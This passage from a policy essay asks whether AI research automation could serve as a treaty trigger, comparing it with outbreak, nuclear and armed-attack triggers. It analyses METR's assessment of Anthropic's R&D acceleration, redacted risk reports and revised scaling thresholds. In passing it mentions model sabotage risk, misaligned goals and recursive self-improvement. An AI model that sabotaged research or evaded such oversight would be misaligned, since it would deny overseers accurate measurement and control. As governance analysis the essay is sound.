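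Simple arithmetic shows how these fears affect the decision to report. Suppose a government that reports an outbreak will lose *R* to restrictions. If it stays silent, others will find out with probability *p*, and it will then lose *R* plus an additional *S* from lost trust and a larger outbreak. Reporting has the lower expected loss when *R* is less than *p*(*R* + *S*). This requires *S* to exceed *R* if *p* is one half, but only a ninth of *R* if *p* is nine-tenths. The calculation leaves out the foreign help that a report can bring and the benefit to the government's own citizens, both of which favour reporting.

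The regulations affect two of these quantities. Unofficial reports raise *p*, and the WHO tries to keep *R* low by advising against restrictions. The regulations have been more successful at raising *p* than at keeping *R* low. In May 2026, the WHO advised countries outside the region affected by Ebola not to close their borders or limit trade, arguing that such measures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. By 20 May, according to Anderson, the United States had barred citizens of Congo, Uganda and Sudan from entry. The next government to find an unfamiliar virus will know that restrictions can follow despite the WHO's advice.

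A developer that has to report a rise in AI research automation would make the same calculation. If the report leads to a pause, *R* could be very large, and *p* would depend on how much outsiders can find out for themselves.

### When force becomes an armed attack

Armed attacks vary in how clearly they can be dated, even within one conflict. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022, and no informed observer disputes that date. The start of the wider conflict in 2014 is much harder to date. Soldiers without insignia took over Crimea early that year while Moscow denied that they were Russian, and fighting in eastern Ukraine grew over the following months with Russian support that Moscow also denied.

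Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations", but does not define "armed attack". Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding agreement of 1949, takes the term from the Charter, and neither treaty specifies how much force qualifies. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one or more members in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all", and each ally must then take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each ally therefore has to judge whether an armed attack has occurred and what to do about it. The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

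The leading interpretation of "armed attack" comes from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and trained the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and helped mine Nicaraguan harbours. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, because Nicaragua was supplying weapons to rebels there. The judges had to decide whether supplying those weapons would amount to an armed attack.

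The court counted only "the most grave forms of the use of force" as armed attacks. Sending armed bands into another country is an armed attack if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. A "mere frontier incident" is not an armed attack, and neither is giving rebels weapons or logistical support. The American defence therefore failed. The court also held that the victim must itself declare that it has been attacked and ask for help before others can fight on its behalf.

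The judgment gives no figures for scale or effects, such as a number of soldiers, deaths or destroyed buildings. Some judges dissented, and lawyers have argued ever since about where a frontier incident ends. Like Annex 2, the test specifies what the decision-maker should consider but leaves the threshold to judgement.

The court has also considered whether small attacks can be counted together. Nicaraguan troops had made incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica, but the judges had too little information to decide whether these amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively". In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States relied on a series of attacks on ships in the Persian Gulf, which it blamed on Iran. The judges did not find Iran's responsibility proved, and added that even "taken cumulatively" the incidents did not seem serious enough. So the court has treated accumulation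 as a possibility but has never found that a series of attacks crossed the threshold.

NATO went further at its Brussels summit in June 2021, where its leaders recognised that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack. The North Atlantic Council, where all the allies sit, would decide case by case. A hostile state could break into hospitals, power companies and ministries for two years without any single intrusion justifying a military response, and nobody could name the one that took the total past the threshold. The allies accepted this when they chose the word "cumulative". They stopped requiring a discrete event because a rule limited to single, dramatic attacks would let an opponent do unlimited damage through many smaller ones.

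Of these triggers, this one comes closest to the problem of AI research automation. It shows that governments are willing to write a condition about a gradual process into a defence policy, but not that such a condition works. NATO has never invoked Article 5 over cyber activity. Albania considered asking for it in 2022, after a cyberattack that it blamed on Iran disrupted government services, but decided against it. The vagueness has some deterrent value, since an attacker can't be sure of staying just below the threshold. But it also means that an ally that wants to stay out of a conflict can always argue that the threshold hasn't been reached.

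### Evidence that others can examine

The premise that treaty triggers rest on discrete events is therefore only partly true. It holds well for a reactor explosion or an invasion, but poorly for an epidemic of unknown size or a long campaign of cyberattacks. In those cases, the clear date is when people decide that the trigger has been met, a judgement they make under uncertainty and sometimes get wrong. The need for judgement alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject AI triggers.

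These triggers differ from AI thresholds in degree, and much of the difference lies in the evidence available to those making the judgement. A virologist in another country can retest a blood sample, and the mistaken case in Kinshasa shows how quickly a second test can correct an error. A hospital in Kampala can find a patient whom the authorities in Ituri missed. After an armed attack, the victim holds the wreckage, or the logs of the damaged computers, and has strong reason to show them to its allies. Experts may still disagree about whether an outbreak is extraordinary or an attack grave enough, but more than one party can inspect the cases and damage in dispute.

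Unlike an outbreak or an armed attack, a rise in the share of research that AI does causes no illness and leaves no wreckage in another country. Officials would have to decide how large an increase is serious, as the contact points did with their dengue reports, and they would have to rely mostly on the developer for the size of the increase.

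## Why AI research automation has no clear moment of crossing

Officials deciding how large an increase is serious could start from the capability thresholds for AI research automation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published. These thresholds are part of voluntary safety policies that the companies often revise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its fifth version that year. The OpenAI definition below comes from its April 2025 framework and the Google DeepMind definition from its September 2025 framework, and later versions may differ.

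| Developer | What AI can do | How fast progress is | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Twice as fast, plausibly because of automation | The fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI, lower level | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | No test | Its researchers in 2024 |
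| OpenAI, higher level | Outperform human research scientists | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Substantially faster | Historical rates, with no figure |

Anthropic's pace test sets the threshold at an acceleration factor of 2 and OpenAI's sets it at 5, while Google DeepMind gives no number. Governments that started from the companies' thresholds, as AI Safety Connect proposed, would first have to choose between thresholds that AI may reach years apart.

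Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration". For the second condition, the company must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computers, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

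Analysts would have to estimate each of these from months of data. A company could announce the day it concluded that the threshold had been crossed, but that date, like the date of a WHO emergency declaration, would only show when a decision was made.

### What a doubled rate of progress requires

Developers make models more capable mainly by training them with more computing power (compute) and by finding algorithms that get more out of the same compute. These gains multiply. In the example in Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which is equivalent to using nine times as much compute with the old algorithms. Two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that gain in one year.

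Suppose compute still only triples, because a company can't build data centres any faster. Algorithms then have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, so algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double.

The result depends on the share of normal progress that comes from compute, *w*, counting each tripling as an equal step. Let *a* be the acceleration factor. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must run at (*a* − *w*)/(1 − *w*) times its old pace. In the policy's example, *w* is one half, so a factor of 2 requires three times the old pace. If *w* were one third, the same factor would require two and a half times the old pace. OpenAI's factor of 5, with *w* at one half, would require nine years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

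According to a footnote in the policy, this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and thinking twice as fast does not make the experiments finish sooner. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the difference with a simple economic model. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour grows, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling researchers' output then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4, and overall progress, half of which comes from compute, by a factor of only 1.2. To triple the pace of algorithmic progress, researchers would have to get nine times as much done.

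Cotra estimates that labour must speed up four- to ninefold for overall progress to double. Keeping progress at that rate may take about a tenfold speedup, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and the square-root relationship is a convenient assumption that nobody has measured inside a developer. But if anything besides labour limits research, doubling productivity is easier than doubling the rate of progress. The lower OpenAI level concerns productivity, since giving every researcher an assistant adds at most about one extra worker per researcher.

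Several published figures could be mistaken for acceleration factors. One is the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic, which the company's *When AI builds itself* describes as "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Anthropic also reported a fourfold gain in productivity with its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this to mean that AI helped as much as if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour that passed, and considered it very unlikely. Even if it were true, the square-root model would give an acceleration factor of only about 1.5. A treaty that said only "twice as fast" could therefore refer to code, labour or overall progress, and the parties might reach those three points years apart.

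### An outside estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed public attempt to measure an acceleration factor is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

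METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, which covered unreleased models, on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and did not ask to try those models itself.

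The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores from many tests into one number, so that analysts can plot different generations of models on the same scale. METR found that the number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects the scatter of the data under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have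 been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

The causes of faster progress are harder to measure than its speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80 percent, and thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times the earlier rate, an 80 percent share means that AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. That easily meets Anthropic's requirement that automation be a substantial cause, but it would fail a stricter clause that required automation alone to double the rate.

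Readers can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic used its right to redact what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them publicly. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

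The public data allow for other explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that speed-up to AI agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's scores show a single bend of about the same size a year or so later, and the company may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training.

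If nostalgebraist is right, the factor would have risen once and then levelled off, and Anthropic's condition about further acceleration would not be met. METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 partly agrees with this. But METR had evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, so its judgement that AI is now the main cause deserves some extra weight, though it is hard to know how much while that evidence remains secret.

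The estimate also rose within weeks as new models came in. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The documentation for its Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and METR's additional unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz also reported that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

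Anthropic's threshold of 2 is inside METR's interval, so the measurement alone doesn't show whether the company had crossed it by October 2026, and informed readers disagree. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thought it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that models from mid-July had already crossed it, while Anthropic told investors around the start of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

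### Tests that models outgrow

More data may not narrow the interval, because AI tests tend to saturate and lose precision as models improve. Once a model solves nearly every problem in a test, a much better model can score only slightly higher. The result then depends on the few remaining problems, so a handful of lucky or unlucky attempts can change it a lot.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows how this happens. It is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The larger collection reduced the upper end of the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

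*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributes to METR's original chart a doubling time of four months. At that rate, progress from 5.3 to 66 hours would take more than fourteen months. If a treaty had set a trigger at 20 hours, nobody in March 2026 could have ruled out either that Opus 4.6 was well past it or that the crossing was still most of a year away.

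In August, Anthropic reported that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. According to Benzinga (2026), the company still believed that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but was less confident of this than before. By 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported the same problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's index-based estimate for Anthropic has the same weakness, because the tests behind AECI are also increasingly saturated.

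METR has responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which show clear limits in what models can do. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for a treaty because deciding what to investigate next is a large part of research, and automatic scoring cannot check it. An index built from coding and mathematics problems could rise rapidly while people still did the hardest parts of the work, and it might barely change if models became good at those parts.

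Analysts can measure the rate of improvement more reliably than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly five months of progress at four months per doubling. This favours an acceleration test over a fixed level of ability, although the reanalysis could not rule out that stronger experts attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

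Benchmarks may also misrepresent ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real projects are messier than test problems, and even a large gap does not rule out rapid growth. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A government that relied on a benchmark could therefore disagree with one that relied on records of real work about both how long time horizons are and how fast they are growing.

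Developers have suggested other measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, along with oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Later training with reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems but does not affect pretraining loss, so a model could become much better at research with no change in its loss. Both companies' loss curves also decline over time, so somebody would again have to choose where on the curve to set a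 limit.

### When a trigger at 2 would fire

A hypothetical example shows how much measurement error can affect the date. Suppose the acceleration factor starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.1 a month, reaching 2 in month 10. Analysts can measure it to within 25 percent either way, somewhat better than METR could do for Anthropic. A treaty activates a duty to slow down when the factor reaches 2, but does not specify how certain the parties must be that it has.

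A cautious government might argue that the duty applies once the factor could be 2, which is when the upper bound reaches 2. The upper bound is 1.25 times the estimate, so this happens in month 6, when the estimate is 1.6. A government that wants to keep going might insist on proof, so that the duty applies only once the lower bound reaches 2. That requires an estimate of about 2.67, which is reached shortly before month 17. The central estimate itself reaches 2 in month 10.

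| What has to reach 2 | Month | True factor by then | Month, with a twelve-month average | True factor by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The upper bound | 6 | 1.6 | 12 | 2.2 |
| The central estimate | 10 | 2.0 | 16 | 2.6 |
| The lower bound | 17 | 2.7 | 23 | 3.3 |

The last two columns assume that analysts average the factor over the past twelve months. One strong or weak release can distort a shorter average, since a developer finishes only a few important models a year. But when a quantity rises steadily, its average over the past year equals its value six months ago, so averaging delays every date by about six months. On the central estimate, the duty would begin when the true factor was already 2.6.

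METR's comparison also covers about a year, so 1.9 is an average. If the factor rose steadily at Anthropic during that time, it was above 1.9 by October 2026. If it jumped once and then levelled off, as nostalgebraist suspects, the average does not lag in this way.

Without averaging, the earliest and latest dates for the crossing are eleven months apart, and either can be defended honestly and with correct arithmetic. In those eleven months, the developer makes as much progress as it would have made in almost two years at the old pace. A government that waits for proof gets more evidence, but it then has a much more advanced technology to control.

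The gradual rise would be less of a problem if analysts could measure the factor precisely. With a margin of error of 5 percent, the upper bound would reach 2 in month 9 and the lower bound in month 11, and most governments could accept a two-month disagreement. Countries enforce speed limits even though a car accelerates smoothly, because a radar gun can measure its speed precisely. The research-automation trigger combines a gradual rise with a wide error band, and it also requires a baseline and a judgement about causes.

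METR's actual interval would divide governments along the same lines, because each could cite it in support of its position. The upper bound of 2.8 is well past Anthropic's threshold, the central estimate of 1.9 is slightly short of it, and the lower bound of 1.5 is far below it.

### Whether a treaty could wait for an abrupt step

Progress could still come in sudden steps, and a treaty might try to use one as its triggering event, such as a jump in ability with a single new model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from what the Claude Mythos Preview model appeared to achieve. Mowshowitz accepts that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a step and that the rate of progress otherwise did not change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's published data and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as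 before, matches them quite well.

Analysts can date a new model (for unreleased models, METR used the day most Anthropic employees got access), but they learn only later whether it was a turning point. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two reasons Mythos may not have been one. Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of compute, in which case later models could fall back towards the old trend, or it may have tuned the model to its internal tests, which would exaggerate the jump. It takes several more models to tell a temporary jump from a lasting change in the speed of progress, and by then it may be too late to act usefully. A treaty triggered by jumps would also have no effect on a developer that reached the same ability through many small improvements.

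Even in a fast forecast, the change to full substitution takes months, although the ability to replace a research staff completely seems like a more definite threshold. METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The fast forecast comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes. He extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps close to full automation by the end of that year.

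Anthropic would also have trouble recognising the endpoint. The test is whether its models "would be able to" replace its staff, and the company is unlikely to check by actually replacing them. Someone would have to judge whether the few tasks people still do require a person or are left to people out of habit. The test also depends on cost, so a model that is too expensive today may qualify next month because computing has become cheaper, with no change in its abilities.

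More importantly, most of the acceleration could come before the last task is automated. In May 2026 METR (2026), in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised the company for overlooking this possibility. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of the researchers' work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then takes 1 − *s* of the time it used to, so the researchers get 1/(1 − *s*) times as much done. In the square-root model, with half of normal progress coming from compute, the results are as follows:

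| Share of research work done by AI | Researchers' output | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 1.2 |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 2.1 |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 5.5 |

These figures are only illustrative, because AI takes time to do its part, people have to check its work, and a developer would probably start projects it could not have attempted before. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Overall progress doubles while people still do about a tenth of the work, and a treaty triggered only by full substitution would not have been triggered by then.

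The table also supports part of the case for abrupt change. AI's share rises by only nine percentage points between the last two rows, but the acceleration factor more than doubles. A developer whose staff saw only steady automation could go from moderate to extreme acceleration within a few months, especially if each new model helped automate the next group of tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

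If so, the final stretch might look like an event to people outside the company, but governments would have little time to respond. At 5.5 times the old pace, a dangerous ability that had been six years away would arrive in about thirteen months. Nuclear accident treaties can use a release as their trigger because neighbours can still shelter people and restrict food after the cloud arrives. A government that waited for full substitution would have about one year to complete three years of preparation.

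## Developers as the main source of the measurements

A government that wanted to act before full substitution would have to track the acceleration factor while it was still rising, and developers hold nearly all the figures it would need. Chan and Huamani noted that the public learns about advanced AI and its risks mainly from the companies. The Trump administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves.

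Outside testers also depend on the companies for evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. Anthropic supplied the main evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

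Self-reporting is common in treaties, so it doesn't rule out a trigger. What matters more is how much else the reporting party controls.

### Four roles and who holds them

Someone has to define the threshold, produce the data, interpret the data and declare a crossing. In terms of the six parts of a trigger, defining the threshold means writing the condition, the decider declares a crossing, and the observer produces and interprets the data, though different people can do those two jobs.

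| Role | Nuclear accident | Outbreak | Armed attack | AI research automation at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the threshold | Governments, in the convention | Governments, in the health regulations | Governments, in treaties, and international judges | Anthropic |
| Producing the data | The state that had the accident, and its neighbours' monitoring stations | National governments, foreign hospitals and laboratories | The victim and its allies | Anthropic |
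| Interpreting the data | The state that had the accident, and foreign scientists | National officials, the WHO and outside experts | The victim and each ally | Anthropic, with some outside review |
| Declaring a crossing | The state that had the accident | The head of the WHO | The victim, then each ally | Anthropic |

An attacker holds none of these roles. A government with an outbreak supplies much of the data but doesn't make the final decision. The nuclear convention comes closest to the AI case because only the state that had the accident can declare it, and no state declared one after the ruthenium cloud of 2017. But Russia, the suspected source, could not rewrite the convention alone or stop laboratories in Milan or Vienna from measuring the air.

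Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic has crossed the threshold "if we determine that" certain conditions hold. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company.

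Both are co-founders of Anthropic. External reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone who works there. The policy therefore requires more independence from reviewers, who comment on a determination, than from the people who make it.

The company has some internal checks. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version of each Risk Report, its regular assessment of the dangers from its models, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Crudely falsified figures would be hard to hide from so many people, but a debatable choice of baseline is much less likely to prompt a complaint.

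### How the definition changed

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and the ability to cause dramatic acceleration. Crossing the lower level obliged the company to identify in writing the main risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced those risks.

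On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but wrote in the same statement that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was close to what a crossing would have required, so the uncertainty of the determination mattered less.

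Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new threshold was the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.0 removed the separate threshold for automating entry-level research, which Anthropic had just found hard to rule out.

The rewrite had a wider purpose, though its timing looks bad. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.0 therefore separated what the company planned to do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry but could not promise to do alone. It also introduced the Risk Reports, which Anthropic must now publish every three to six months.

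Readers soon noticed that the new threshold could mean AI doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, on 2 April, specified the rate of improvement. In the square-root model from the previous section, that reading requires researchers to get nine times as much done, rather than twice as much.

Anthropic said on its website that the revision did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but wrote in the policy's changelog that it had made "some substantive changes" to better reflect the original intent. Both descriptions can be true if the company had always meant the threshold to refer to the rate of improvement. An outsider who had understood the threshold differently would still have seen it change considerably.

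Version 3.4, on 8 July, dealt with a harder case, in which good ideas are running out and the pace of progress would halve without AI. If AI doubles that reduced pace, models improve only as fast as they did before. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect that.

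That is sensible if the worry is that governments will run out of time, but less convincing if the worry is that people will stop noticing mistakes, because AI in this example contributes as much to progress as it would at a company whose pace had doubled. Only the condition about replacing the entire research staff would detect such a case, and only late. Anthropic acknowledged in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

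Each of these three revisions either raised the threshold or excluded a reading under which the company would have crossed it sooner. An honest company could easily produce this pattern, since early thresholds for a poorly understood danger may well be too sensitive. In 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as a trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer believed they were necessary at the level it had chosen. But a government would probably suspect bad faith, without waiting for an explanation, if a rival revised a treaty threshold three times in under five months and always in its own favor.

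### METR's objections to the February report

Anthropic's first Risk Report concluded in February that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had supplied non-public material for the review.

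A large part of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a no.

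METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and other indicators that would give earlier warning. Anthropic prepared corrections, and METR published its original review alongside one that took them into account. Outside review ought to work this way, although the report had already been public for some time.

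A later poll shows why surveys are weak evidence for a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* describes an informal Slack poll in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji reactions. On average, they estimated that their October work went about twelve times as fast with the strongest model available inside the company. METR regarded the poll as very loose evidence.

The number could be compatible with an acceleration factor of about 2, even though it is much higher. If researchers really got 12 times as much done, the square-root model would give a factor of about 2.2. If they overestimated by a factor of two and the true figure was 6, it would give about 1.7. The threshold lies between these two factors, and an emoji vote can't be expected to distinguish a sixfold increase in output from a twelvefold one.

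### The August report and its private version

Anthropic published its second assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. The report describes the position on 15 July, one week after the new definition took effect. It includes a section on the change, so readers could see that the company had revised the threshold before applying it.

In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The speed-up was therefore below the threshold, though SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident of this than before.

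METR also read a private version of the report, which was less reassuring. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

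The two versions could both have been truthful. Someone who thinks a quantity is probably 1.9 but could be 2.1 can truthfully report either that it is below 2 or that it may be above. But readers of the public version would have concluded that the threshold had not been reached, while the private version left that uncertain. If a treaty duty had depended on that sentence, its wording would have decided whether the duty applied.

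METR published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called the "early warning threshold". At double the old pace, developers make as much progress in sixteen weeks as they used to make in more than seven months.

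Meanwhile, in the filing for its share offering, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of such a filing, so its lawyers have good reason to mention anything that might soon happen. The sentence is therefore a warning to buyers of shares rather than a determination, and it may not reflect any new measurement. But it gave investors a stronger impression that the threshold was close than the public had received in August.

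The word "imminently" is awkward for Anthropic because its policy covers a doubled rate of progress that the company observes "or expects". If that includes a rate the company expects to reach soon, Anthropic came close to telling investors that it had already met this part of the definition. There is no conflict if it includes only a current rate that analysts have not finished measuring. The text allows both readings, and the responsible scaling officer chooses between them.

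Cotra went further than METR or Anthropic and concluded from METR's public report and the policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, and so had less information than they did. Even with more information, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

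As of early December, Anthropic does not seem to have announced that a capability threshold was crossed, and nobody else has the authority to announce it. If this had been an outbreak, the head of the WHO could have heard both sides and decided within days. The decision might have been wrong, but everyone would have known when it was made.

### The developers' side

Anthropic has reasonable answers to much of this criticism. It wrote the 2024 definition when models could do little research and nobody knew which abilities would matter, so it could hardly have kept that definition. A clear threshold is also better than an ambiguous one, even if the clear one is higher. The company published every revision and usually gave its reasons, so outsiders can reconstruct the history and criticise it.

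The redactions have a safety rationale as well as a commercial one, because publishing the details could help other developers go faster and so add to the acceleration being measured. McCandlish made this argument in November and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Both points are right, and publishing more or less of the report cannot satisfy both, but giving a small group of officials access to the full evidence might. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but suggested that Congress should obtain the complete version, by subpoena if necessary.

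Anthropic also went beyond what its policy required. The policy requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had determined that no model had. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review in other cases but had not done so for the August report. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR the private version of the report and about eleven weeks of access to data and staff.

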